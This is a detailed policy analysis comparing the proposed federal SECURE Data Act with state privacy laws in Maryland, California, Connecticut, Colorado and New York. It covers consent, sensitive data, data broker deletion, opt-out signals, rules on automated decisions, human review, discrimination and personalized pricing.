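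The office wrote its report before the law took effect, so its staffing figures don't cover what it has done since. They do give reason to doubt that copying Maryland's wording would be enough. Fitzgerald told Congress that "we know what is needed", beginning with strong data minimization. Maryland's legislature has passed such a rule, but it has not yet been enforced for a full year, so there is little evidence of its effects.

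### Beneficial uses and consent

The main argument for the bill's looser rule is that some uses of data help people who never requested them. Section 10 requires the Commerce Department to consider "beneficial uses of personal data" when it studies opt-out tools. The bill does not define the phrase, but section 11 protects several such uses, including fraud prevention, product recalls and public-interest research supervised by an independent review board.

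Maryland also permits most of these uses. Its law has exceptions for fraud and recalls, and it exempts data from medical and other research that follows the federal rules on human subjects. The disagreement is over product development. Suppose the soccer company wants to study a year of location histories to design a carpool tool. Maryland would not allow the study even if every parent agreed, because parents don't need it to see the schedule. The company could offer a basic carpool tool first and use the location of parents who chose it, but that is a slower way to find out what people want.

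Supporters such as Bridegan, who defended the consent rule in June, can also argue that adults should decide for themselves. A parent who wants to trade her location data for a free subscription could do so under the bill but not in Maryland. Maryland's ban protects people who would agree to a request without reading it, but it also restricts people who would read the request and agree.

Consent deserves more weight when people can refuse. Someone choosing among five running apps can pick the one that does not sell her location, but a soccer parent has no such choice because the league picks the app. Maryland's rule is easier to defend for apps like the league's. A compromise could keep strict necessity for services that people cannot realistically avoid and allow consent elsewhere.

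### Health data and biometric data

The bill's consent rule covers health data only if the data discloses a diagnosis, a limit that the state attorneys general criticized. If the soccer company also ran an adult league and asked players why they had missed a match, the rule would cover the answer "torn ligament," but the company could sell the answer "my knee hurts when I run" to an insurer unless the player opted out.

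Maryland protects data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health status, including data on reproductive care and gender-affirming treatment. Both answers would qualify if the company used them to mark players as unfit. Because the test depends on how the company uses the data, Maryland's health category might not cover a chat message in which a player mentioned his asthma if the company merely stored it. The bill's definition would cover that message.

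Maryland's list includes data on a person's sex life, national origin, and status as transgender or nonbinary, none of which the bill names. The Maryland General Assembly also banned the use of virtual boundaries within 1,750 feet of mental health or reproductive health clinics to track visitors or send them notifications about their health data. The bill has no equivalent ban, so a company could draw such a boundary around a clinic if the people it tracked had consented to the use of their location.

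A more serious gap is that the definition of biometric data excludes data generated from photographs and recordings. FPF traces this wording to Virginia. Almost all face recognition begins with a photograph or video, so the exclusion would remove most face recognition data from the sensitive category.

The exclusion also conflicts with the rest of the definition, which names a "voiceprint" as an example of biometric data, because software normally makes voiceprints from audio recordings. A voiceprint might still count as biometric data if a bank's telephone system analyzed a caller's voice without recording it, but a company that made voiceprints from saved calls could claim the exclusion.

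Maryland has the same exclusion, except that data from a photograph or recording counts as biometric if a company generates it to identify a specific consumer. Suppose the soccer app scanned team photographs so that each parent could find every picture of her child. The resulting face templates would be sensitive data in Maryland, and the company could not sell them or use them to train another product. Under the bill, they would not be biometric data. Adding Maryland's exception to the federal definition would remove most of this difference.

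### Manipulative consent screens

The bill relies heavily on consent but does not ban dark patterns. Fitzgerald says more than a dozen state laws ban them. The soccer app could show a bright button marked "Accept and see Saturday's game" above a gray link to a page with a dozen switches. Under the bill, a court would have to decide whether pressing the button counted as valid consent.

In Maryland, consent does not count if a company obtains it through a design with the "substantial effect of subverting user autonomy, decision making, or choice", or through any practice that the FTC calls a dark pattern. Accepting broad terms of use, or closing or hovering over a piece of content, does not count as consent either. A company must make consent as easy to withdraw as it was to give, and must stop using the data within 30 days of a withdrawal. The SECURE Data Act has no rule on withdrawing consent.

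The FTC could treat some of these screens as deceptive under its existing powers, but it would have to prove deception case by case. With a definition like Maryland's, companies know in advance which screens to avoid. Omitting that definition also matters more in the federal bill than it would in Maryland, where companies can't sell a person's location even with consent.

### Parental consent for teenagers

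Fitzgerald objects that the bill would require a parent's consent before a company processes any of a teenager's personal data. Section 16 largely supports her reading. Its rule on data "collected from" teenagers has no exception for trivial information, so a 14-year-old's username or favorite team would count as sensitive. FPF reads the definition the same way.

Read literally, the teenage rule covers only data "collected from" the teenager. It would not apply to the name and position that a mother types into the soccer app for her 14-year-old, a photograph that a coach uploads, or a profile that the company buys from a data broker, though some of this data might be sensitive for another reason. Maryland avoids the problem for younger children by protecting the data "of" a child, whatever its source.

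Fitzgerald also predicts that companies would need permission every time they wanted to use a teenager's data, and that parents would ignore the constant pop-ups. This is unlikely because the bill's definition of verifiable consent lets a parent authorize both the present processing and "any subsequent use" in one request, so a parent might see one screen for each app. Parents may instead be asked too rarely, since a single click when a child joins a team could cover uses nobody has thought of yet.

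A more practical difficulty is that a company needs the parent's permission before it collects anything from the teenager. An app would normally ask a 14-year-old for a parent's email address, but that address is itself personal data collected from a teen. The COPPA rules solve this for younger children by letting a company collect a parent's contact details to ask for consent. The bill has no such exception for teenagers. Its definition mentions a "request for authorization", so a court would probably allow the app to ask for the address, but Congress could easily make this explicit.

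Section 11 might also loosen the rule, because under it nothing in the Act restricts a company's ability to provide a service that a consumer specifically requests. A company could argue that a 14-year-old's own request for the app removes the need to ask a parent. If a court agreed, the rule would lose much of its effect. If the court disagreed, teenagers would need a parent's permission for almost every account they opened with a large company, even on a site about depression or sexual health that they might not want a parent to know about.

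Maryland bans companies from selling the data of anyone under 18, or using it for targeted advertising, if they knew or should have known the person's age. Legislators removed wording that would have allowed sales with the teenager's consent. The SECURE Data Act would replace these bans, along with many state laws on children's online safety, with a parent's decision, so a company could sell a 14-year-old's location if a parent agreed. The bill would also let parents approve every app, while a 14-year-old in Maryland can now sign up without a parent's approval.

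The bill would give a 16-year-old no special protection. The soccer company could sell the record of every team she had joined unless she opted out.

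## California's one-step deletion and opt-out signals

Californians can ask every registered data broker to delete their data through a single request to the state. California's older privacy law made people write to each broker separately, and few did, since people rarely write to companies they have never heard of. In their latest disclosures, close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers reported no deletion requests from Californians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*.

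California's 2023 Delete Act replaced those separate requests with the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, runs it. The SECURE Data Act would almost certainly override the Delete Act and would create only a national list of brokers.

### How the deletion platform works

A user first proves through another state department's system that she lives in California. She then enters her name, email addresses and phone numbers, and can also add her car's identification number or her phone's advertising ID. The process takes less than ten minutes, according to CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026).

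According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), the platform uses a method called hashing to turn each detail a user enters into a scrambled code. A broker runs its own records through the same formula and compares the codes. If two codes match, the broker knows which record to delete. If none match, it learns nothing about the user. A broker that has only an old email address for a user won't find her record unless she enters that address too.

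People could sign up from January 1, 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on August 1. They must collect new requests at least every 45 days, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion Obligations Under DROP Are Here* explains. They must also delete any data they later acquire about the same person. Results can take up to 90 days to appear. Brokers may keep public records and anything the person gave them directly. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day for each person.

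CalPrivacy counted 581 registered brokers on June 2, the day before the House hearing, and more than 650 by early October. Sign-ups have grown faster:

| Date in 2026 | Californians signed up |
|---|---|
| February 27 | More than 242,000 |
| June 2 | More than 300,000 |
| August 25 | More than 500,000 |
| November 24 | More than 600,000 |

The February figure comes from PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* (2026), the August figure from MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026), and the latest from Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026). Despite this growth, only about 1.5 percent of Californians have used the platform.

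In October CalPrivacy reported that 99 percent of users had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70 percent by 100 or more. It described these as results from the first three months, although brokers had been processing requests for only two. By late November the average user had obtained more than 200 deletions, according to Tom Kemp, the agency's director. Because brokers report these results to the platform themselves and independent audits do not begin until 2028, the figures are good evidence that brokers are responding to requests but weaker evidence that they have deleted the data.

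### The federal registry

Section 5 of the bill would give brokers 12 months from enactment to register with the FTC. The public registry, due six months later, would have a search box and, for each broker, links to its privacy policy and to instructions for exercising the bill's rights. Consumers would have to follow each broker's instructions themselves.

| | California | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|
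| Find the brokers | Unnecessary | Search the FTC registry |
| Prove who she is | Once, to the state | To each broker |
| Ask for deletion | Once | Once for each broker |
| Wait for an answer | Up to 90 days | 45 days, or 90 if the broker needs longer |
| Data the broker buys later | Same request covers it | May need a new request |

A Californian therefore takes two steps, proving her residence and filing the request. Under the bill, she would have to open each broker's instructions, send a request and prove her identity, which makes 1,950 steps for 650 brokers. At five minutes per broker, this would take 54 hours, compared with ten minutes now. The actual total would be lower because the bill defines brokers more narrowly, but she could not safely skip many of them because the registry would not show which ones had a file on her.

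If a consumer paid a company to send the requests for her, a broker could refuse to deal with the company. The bill gives the right to "a consumer" and mentions only parents as able to act on a consumer's behalf.

Her requests might also achieve less, because the bill lets a business keep data it got from someone other than the consumer if it uses the data only for exempt purposes. That rule covers the marketing lists a retailer bought, but it covers nearly everything a broker holds, because brokers seldom get data from the people it describes. EFF is right that the bill treats a request to delete such data as little more than an opt-out.

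California also requires data brokers to disclose more in its registry. They must state whether they collect data on minors, immigration status, reproductive health or precise location. They must also state whether they shared data in the past year with law enforcement, a foreign actor such as China, or a developer of generative AI, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). The agency has found brokers giving false answers. The fine for a false answer is $200 for each day it stays in the registry.

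Under the bill, brokers would tell the FTC what categories of data they sell, whether they vet buyers and what breaches they have reported. The bill does not require the FTC to publish any of this, and brokers would not have to say in their registrations who buys the data.

People in other states would still gain something. The state attorneys general cite only five states with broker registries: California, Connecticut, Oregon, Texas and Vermont. Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* (2026) notes that early in 2026 only California had a deletion system covering all its registered brokers. Even a slow procedure would help someone in Ohio, which has neither a registry nor a privacy law, but Congress could provide that procedure without closing California's platform.

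### Who counts as a data broker

Under section 16 of the bill, only companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling data on non-customers count as brokers. Suppose a company takes in $500 million a year, $200 million of it from selling profiles of people who have never dealt with it. California would treat it as a broker, but the bill would not, because those sales make up only 40 percent of its revenue. The company would still have to answer deletion requests, like any other business the bill covers, but it would not appear in the registry.

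The threshold therefore favors large, diversified firms. CalPrivacy's *Board decisions* include orders under the Delete Act against S&P Global, best known for credit ratings, and Clarivate, which sells access to scientific and patent databases. Neither is likely to earn half its revenue from selling data about people, so neither would probably have to join the federal registry.

The bill's narrow definition of a sale leaves out other data brokers. A firm that swaps files with another firm receives no money, so the swap does not count toward the 50 percent threshold. A firm that keeps its files and charges advertisers for placing ads could argue that it sells advertising, not data. The bill would also exempt very small brokers, because it applies only to businesses with data on at least 100,000 people.

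Without a revenue test, a magazine that occasionally rents out a list of names it bought elsewhere might have to register alongside companies that only sell data, and a longer registry is harder to use. But the test measures how much a company depends on selling data, which matters little to the people in its files. A test based on the number of people whose data a company sells would exclude the magazine and include the $500 million company.

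### How opt-out signals work

DROP applies only to data brokers. Twelve states require companies to honor universal opt-out signals on the websites people visit: California, Oregon, Colorado and Montana in the West; Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota in the middle of the country; and Maryland, Delaware, New Jersey, Connecticut and New Hampshire in the East.

The main signal is Global Privacy Control, which lets a user opt out without a form. When she switches it on, her browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request for a web page. The site's software should read that line before it loads any advertising trackers, then block the ones that would sell her data or use it for targeted ads.

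An opt-out signal contains no name or email address, so it normally covers only the browser that sent it. If the user is logged in, the site can apply the choice to their account, and so to their other devices. The signal does not reach most phone apps, and it cannot retrieve data that a site has already sold.

Firefox and Brave have the opt-out signal built in, and EFF's free extension Privacy Badger adds it to other browsers. Chrome and Safari did not offer it when California passed the Opt Me Out Act in 2025. That law takes effect in January 2027 and requires browsers to include an easy-to-use signal, according to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Section 15 of the federal bill would probably override the California law.

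The bill would let companies ignore opt-out signals. If Congress later required companies to honor them, the signals would still do little unless it also changed two of the bill's other rules. One requires a company to act on an opt-out only after it "authenticates the consumer", which it cannot do from an anonymous browser signal. The other exempts pseudonymous data, such as a browsing history stored under a random number, which is most of what an advertising company knows about an anonymous visitor.

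An opt-out signal lets someone who visits 80 shopping and news sites in a month turn on one switch instead of making 80 separate requests. In handling those requests, some sites might also ask for her email address to confirm who she is, and so learn more about her than they knew before.

### The Commerce Department study

The Commerce Department's report on universal opt-outs would be due three years after enactment, but state laws would lose force after two. Companies could therefore ignore the signals for a year before the report appeared. Section 10, which requires the report, would also take effect only after two years, so the department would have no legal duty to start work before then.

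Supporters have given few reasons for studying the technology first. In *The SECURE Data Act*, the Coalition for Healthcare Communication, a trade group for health advertising, welcomes the absence of a mandate because the bill "favors direct, site-specific interactions over browser-based signals". That is a reason to prefer no signal at all, and the coalition does not explain what could be learned from a study.

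One argument for choosing site by site is that a reader may want her local newspaper to earn money from targeted ads but not a gambling site, and a single switch applies to both. Connecticut partly addresses this problem. A company there must obey the signal, but if the signal conflicts with a loyalty program the customer has joined, the company may tell her about the conflict and ask which she prefers.

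The conditions in section 10 suggest other worries, since the department may consider only technologies that require an "affirmative, freely given, and unambiguous choice", that an average consumer can use easily, and that do not "unduly burden" lawful uses of data. The first condition addresses a real dispute. The Brave browser sends the signal by default, so a website cannot tell whether the user chose it. But Connecticut's law already has the first two conditions in nearly the same words, and companies have had to honor signals there since January 2025.

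The third condition gives the best reason for a study. Few people have used the signals so far, and nobody yet knows how much advertising revenue small publishers will lose once every browser in California offers one. The department could measure the loss from 2027 onward, but only while the state requirements stayed in force.

The state attorneys general call the study "wholly unnecessary" because industry has already "widely adopted" the technology. As support, their letter cites a map of state privacy laws, which shows where companies must honor signals but not how many do. CalPrivacy's cases suggest compliance is uneven. On November 17 it announced a $1.55 million fine against the car rental company Hertz, which it accused of failing to process the signals. The same day it ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop sharing browser data with advertising companies until Filson could certify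 that it was following the law.

These cases do not support the argument for a study, though. Hertz failed to act on a working opt-out signal. The agency ordered the company to keep an inventory of its trackers and test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and phones, all of which it can do with existing tools.

### CalPrivacy's enforcement and its future

California's voters created CalPrivacy in 2020, and it is one of the few state agencies that work only on privacy. It issued its largest fine, $2.975 million, to FedEx in November 2026. It has also fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million and PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets to high school games, $1.1 million. In May it joined the state attorney general and district attorneys in a $12.75 million settlement with General Motors over data from drivers' cars.

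The agency has brought 17 actions against data brokers, most of them over failure to register. The fines are often small. Datamasters, which sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease, paid $45,000. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reported that in August the agency settled with an Iowa broker that had allegedly demanded unnecessary information from people who tried to opt out. Companies as large as FedEx and Hertz can easily afford fines of this size, so the orders to change their practices probably matter more.

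The bill would leave CalPrivacy in place but take away most of its work. The agency could not have brought the Hertz case under the bill, because only the FTC and state attorneys general could sue and because ignoring an opt-out signal would be legal. The agency might keep some authority over employees' data, which California protects and the bill exempts, if courts decided that California's rules on that data do not relate to the bill.

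California could move the agency's lawyers and technologists to the attorney general's office, where they could investigate violations of the federal law, but paying for them would be harder. Brokers now pay the state $6,000 a year to register, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, or about $3.9 million a year from 650 brokers. Under the bill, they would pay a fee to the FTC instead.

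For now the agency is expanding its work. CalPrivacy's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists amendments to the rules on opt-out signals for the board's November 6 meeting. Kemp, who led the agency's campaign against the bill, is leaving in December, so his successor will take over just as browsers in California have to start offering the signal.

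## State rules on automated decisions and the bill's treatment of AI

The SECURE Data Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence," and its only direct rule on AI decisions concerns profiling. Section 2(a)(5) lets people opt out when a company relies on profiling to make a decision with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on them. Section 3(j) requires the company to clearly and conspicuously tell them beforehand that it will decide by automated means and how they can opt out.

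Both duties apply only if the company decides with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". The House text also limits significant decisions to refusals of a healthcare service, a rental home or a job, and its exemptions narrow that list. People acting in an employment context are not consumers under the bill, and section 13 exempts job application data, so a rejected applicant would have to argue that the bill's listing of job refusals overrides both provisions. The bill exempts the hospitals and health insurers that HIPAA covers, so the healthcare category would mainly cover businesses such as health apps. It exempts credit-report data but not landlords, so the opt-out would probably not cover a score that a landlord buys from a tenant-screening company.

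The right to opt out covers only outright refusals. A renter could not opt out if a landlord's software demanded triple the usual deposit, because the landlord would not have refused the renter.

### A loan refused in four seconds

Suppose an online lender has 500,000 customers and annual revenue of $80 million. A woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's model gives her a low score and recommends refusing it. An employee opens her file, sees the score and confirms the refusal four seconds later.

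The bill would give the loan applicant no rights over this decision, for three reasons, each sufficient on its own: the employee's click counts as human involvement, loans are not on the list of significant decisions, and the lender is exempt from the whole act as a financial institution under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. She would still have older federal protections. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to tell her if it relied on a credit report, but neither lets her insist that a person reconsider.

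California has detailed rules on automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) took effect on January 1, 2026, but companies that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on those tools. Significant decisions include those about loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare.

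California's rules apply when technology makes a decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Nobody can do that analysis in four seconds, so the rules would still apply despite the reviewer's click.

The car buyer would probably still gain little in California, because the state's privacy statute exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most of what people put in a consumer loan application. The federal law covers only borrowing for personal, family or household purposes, so California's rules would apply if she were borrowing to buy an oven for a bakery.

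Connecticut amended its privacy law in June 2025, and the main changes took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Overhauls Its Data Privacy Act*. Before then, residents could opt out of profiling only when it was used for solely automated decisions, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Privacy and Cybersecurity Client Alert*. They can now opt out of more types of profiling. The state also ended its blanket exemption for businesses covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, according to *Connecticut Legislative AI, Data Privacy Updates*, a summary by the state business association CBIA. It kept an exemption for data that the act regulates, so the data in a loan application remains outside the state law.

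Colorado law would help her most. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. The state postponed its effective date from February to June 30, 2026, and the act drew a federal lawsuit and heavy criticism from industry, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The list of threatened state laws that Fitzgerald gave Congress on June 3 still includes the Colorado AI Act.

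The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers lending and does not exempt lenders. It applies when a system's output "materially influence[s]" a decision, meaning it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the law has no general exclusion for decisions that a human reviews. The law might not apply if a company's staff examined every case and judged it independently, but a four-second review would not meet that standard.

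In Colorado, the lender would have to tell the car buyer that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of the refusal, it would have to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. She could then:

- ask for the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of data it used;
- correct inaccurate data;
- request "meaningful human review" by a trained person with the authority to override the decision, who must look at the primary evidence and may not simply default to the system's output.

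The lender must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that this law does not let anyone opt out of the automated system.

Enforcement could be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the company gets 60 days to fix it, although he can skip that step for knowing or repeated violations. This provision expires in 2030.

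### An apartment instead of a loan

Renting is a better test of the human-review rule because the bill covers it. For example, a large landlord might run its own model on application forms, without buying reports from a screening company, and the model might reject a renter.

The bill gives a rental applicant notice and a chance to opt out if nobody looks at the automated result, but not if a leasing agent clicks to confirm it. She could not easily tell whether a human had taken part, because the landlord owes her notice only when none has. Even a manager's monthly audit of the model might count as "oversight", though an enforcer could reply that the bill means oversight of the particular decision.

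The state attorneys general, who objected to this test in June, read the text correctly. Their claim that people would lose an existing right is true in Connecticut but not in Kentucky, where the opt-out is already limited to solely automated decisions.

The bill's deadline would weaken its opt-out further, because a company has 45 days to act on a request and by then someone else would probably have the apartment. In California, a landlord that receives a renter's opt-out before running her data through the tool cannot use the tool on her data. If it has already started, it must stop within 15 business days. A landlord does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets the renter appeal to a person who understands the tool, considers what she submits and can overturn the decision. Many companies will probably prefer the appeal, since they can then use the tool on every application and have a person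 review only the disputed ones.

The renter in California could also ask how the tool processed her data and what part its output played in the refusal. In Connecticut, she could see the inferences the landlord had drawn about her and contest certain profiling decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*.

| | Car loan refused | Apartment refused | Effect of a four-second human approval |
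|---|---|---|---|
| SECURE Data Act | No rights | Notice and opt-out | Removes both |
| California, from January 2027 | Data mostly exempt | Notice, explanation, and opt-out or appeal | None |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | Data mostly exempt | Opt-out, access to inferences, limited right to contest | Probably none |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, explanation, correction and human review | The same | None |

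A Colorado renter may also be able to opt out under the state's older privacy act. Its rules extend to automated processing that a human reviews, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*.

### Whether the bill would override these rules

Section 15 would almost certainly override the Connecticut and California opt-outs for consumers, because the bill has its own opt-out from automated decisions. California's rules also cover hiring, pay and dismissal. Those employment rules might survive because the bill leaves out data about employees, which is also why Illinois workers might keep control of their fingerprints. Companies would have a better argument that the bill overrides the rules on hiring than those on pay, because it mentions refusing someone an "employment opportunity".

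The bill's effect on Colorado's law is harder to predict. The state could argue that its law regulates decisions, not privacy, and covers subjects the bill ignores, such as insurance and public benefits. But the law defines automated systems by their processing of personal data, and its notices and correction rights resemble the bill's. In the apartment example, the bill would probably override Colorado's law.

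On the loan, Colorado could argue that an act that "does not apply" to the lender cannot shield the lender from state law. The lender would answer that Congress exempted it on purpose and that the exemption is itself a provision of the act. Colorado has the better argument, but a court could reject it, and the car buyer would then lose all her state rights and get nothing in return.

Colorado also requires developers to tell their business customers about a system's known limitations and the kinds of data they used to train it. The bill has no similar rule, so this duty is the most likely to survive, unless Congress also passes the separate draft aimed at state AI laws.

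### How much human review changes

A reasonable argument for the bill's human-review test is that people opt out of automated decisions to have a person look at their case, so opting out adds nothing if a person has already looked. The argument depends on whether reviewers change results.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The bill exempts health insurers, but under its wording all of those rejections would count as involving a human.

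In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which were racially biased. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates at similar rates. When the AI favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time. The participants were not filling real jobs, experienced recruiters might resist more, and the experiment did not cover lending or renting. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that adding a person to the process makes a decision independent of the model.

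The evidence favors rules like California's, which depend on what the reviewer did. These rules are harder to follow and enforce, because a company must train reviewers and give them time, and an enforcer must find out how the reviewers work. The bill's test is easier to apply, but a company could satisfy it by paying someone to click through decisions without reviewing them.

### Discrimination

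Section 3(c) prohibits companies from processing personal data in ways that already violate federal anti-discrimination laws, so it makes no additional conduct illegal.

This matters most for disparate impact claims, which challenge a neutral rule that hurts one group more than others without a good enough reason. The person suing does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. For example, a landlord's model might not use an applicant's race but still reject Black applicants twice as often as white ones because it gives weight to the ZIP code of their last address. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a rejected renter could sue whether or not the bill passed.

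If an online shop used a model to choose which neighborhoods get same-day delivery, and the model left out most of a city's Black neighborhoods, section 3(c) would give the excluded customers no new claim. The federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and theaters but not most shops. Another federal law bans racial discrimination in contracts, but only if it is intentional.

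The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill from 2022, might have prohibited a shop from using personal data in ways that unintentionally discriminate against customers. It barred companies from using personal data in a way that "discriminates in or otherwise makes unavailable the equal enjoyment of goods or services" because of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. This rule applied even if the company had broken no other law. The bill did not say explicitly that an unintended effect was enough to violate the rule, but "otherwise makes unavailable" closely follows a phrase in the Fair Housing Act that the Supreme Court relied on in 2015 to allow claims over unintended effects, so customers would have had a strong argument. The 2022 bill would also have required large companies to assess certain algorithms for disparate impact, which the SECURE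 Data Act would not.

State law could fill some of the gap if the bill did not preempt it. The original Colorado AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, but confirms that companies can be liable under the state's existing antidiscrimination laws. It divides liability between a system's developer and the business that uses it according to their fault, and voids contracts that would shift one party's liability to the other. A developer that sold a biased model to a small landlord therefore could not use the contract to make the landlord bear all the liability.

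Fitzgerald says the laws the bill could override include state civil rights laws, when a company uses personal information to discriminate. A company would argue that section 3(c) deals with discrimination and that Congress deliberately mentioned only federal law there. It could cite *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines*, in which similar wording overrode part of New York's antidiscrimination law. A state would reply that its civil rights law applies to every landlord and shop, whether or not they use data, and has only a remote connection with a privacy act. The state's argument is good in a case of ordinary bias, but weaker when the whole case is about how a model used personal data.

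Federal enforcement would not make up for a loss of state law. The bill bars the FTC from enforcing section 3(c), and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. But the ban names only the FTC, so a state attorney general could apparently sue under section 3(c) and seek compensation for residents, after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem. That would give states a way to enforce federal civil rights law against companies that misuse data. Neither side mentioned this possibility in the June hearing.

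### Assessments before a system is used

Most state privacy laws, unlike the bill, require companies to look for such problems in advance by carrying out impact assessments.

California's new rules require a company to complete an assessment before it uses an automated tool for a significant decision. The company must write down its specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is not specific enough. It must also identify the least data it needs, the tool's logic and limitations, the benefits, and the possible harms, including illegal discrimination. Someone with the authority to help decide whether to go ahead must review and approve the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit the processing if the risks to people's privacy outweigh the benefits.

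In the landlord's case, someone would have to explain in writing why the model uses an applicant's old ZIP code. The company must update the assessment within 45 days of a material change and review it at least every three years. If CalPrivacy or the state attorney general requests a copy, the company has 30 days to provide it. Companies have until the end of 2027 to finish assessments for tools already in use.

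Connecticut added separate impact assessments for significant profiling decisions, according to Covington's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* (2025), and the requirement took effect on August 1, 2026. Colorado, by contrast, dropped the annual assessments required by its 2024 law before any company had to complete one.

An assessment is mostly a company's judgment of itself, and a company that wants to use a tool can usually find benefits to list. California's rules are too new to show whether assessments lead companies to change or abandon tools. Assessments are most clearly useful to investigators. Under the bill, a state attorney general could still use state powers to demand documents from the landlord, but the landlord would not have been required to write any about the model's risks. Without such documents, the attorney general would have to work out the model's design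 and effects, which requires technical staff that few states have.

### Personalized pricing

Fitzgerald's written testimony opens with the example of a grocery store that uses personal data to work out how much a shopper will pay for a carton of eggs. The bill has no rule on this kind of pricing. The shopper could not opt out of it, even if no human took part, because a higher price is not a refusal and the bill's list of significant decisions does not cover eggs.

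She would have some indirect protection. The store would need her consent to set prices using sensitive data, such as her precise location or a diabetes diagnosis. She could also tell data brokers to stop selling information about her, which might leave the store with less data. But she could not stop the store from using its own record of her purchases.

The state rules on automated decisions would not help her much either. Colorado's law covers prices only when they are likely to limit or effectively deny someone's access to housing, credit, insurance or another listed service. It could apply to a lender that offered the car buyer 29 percent interest and similar applicants 12 percent. California's rules list higher prices based on profiling among the harms a company should consider in an assessment, but they do not let shoppers opt out of such pricing.

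Since November 2025, New York has required many companies to disclose next to a price when an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. The bill would probably override that law, because section 3 has its own requirements for telling people how companies use their data. If it did, New Yorkers would have to look for the disclosure in a privacy policy instead of seeing it next to the price.

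Personalized prices can also be lower. A store might send a coupon to a shopper who would otherwise go elsewhere, and a broad ban could end discounts people like. Section 3(e) protects loyalty programs for this reason. New York avoids the problem by only requiring stores to tell shoppers when they personalize prices.

### Innovation, China and the narrower state laws

No Republican mentioned AI at the June hearing, so the case for the bill's rule on automated decisions has to come mostly from general arguments and earlier disputes over state rules. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, made the business argument against CalPrivacy's draft regulations. It said they would turn a limited privacy law into "broad AI regulation", and that opt-outs should cover only significant decisions made without human involvement.

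The California Privacy Protection Agency's final rules largely accept that limit. Manatt says the change brought the rules closer to the European Union's privacy law, which also focuses on fully automated decisions. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments, the agency rejected both a request to put AI back into the definition and a complaint that the definition was still too broad. Supporters of the federal bill can therefore say that California, Kentucky and Europe all start from the same basic test, and that Connecticut did too until July.

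The rules are similar but not identical. California specifies what a reviewer must do, and Kentucky's opt-out covers more kinds of decisions than the bill's, including decisions about loans. The EU's highest court ruled in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The car buyer's four-second refusal could therefore count as automated in the EU, even though an employee confirmed it. An American court would find it much harder to reach that result under the SECURE Data Act, because the bill excludes decisions that involve any human "review, involvement, oversight, or intervention".

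Colorado's decision to replace its AI law is better evidence for the bill's supporters. A state under Democratic control passed the broadest AI law in the country, delayed it and then replaced it before it took effect, evidently because legislators concluded that its duties were too heavy. But the new law is very different from the federal bill. It gives people an explanation and a human review, which the bill does not, and its sponsors include seven Republican state senators. Colorado's bipartisan compromise on automated decisions is also more recent and more specific than the bill's.

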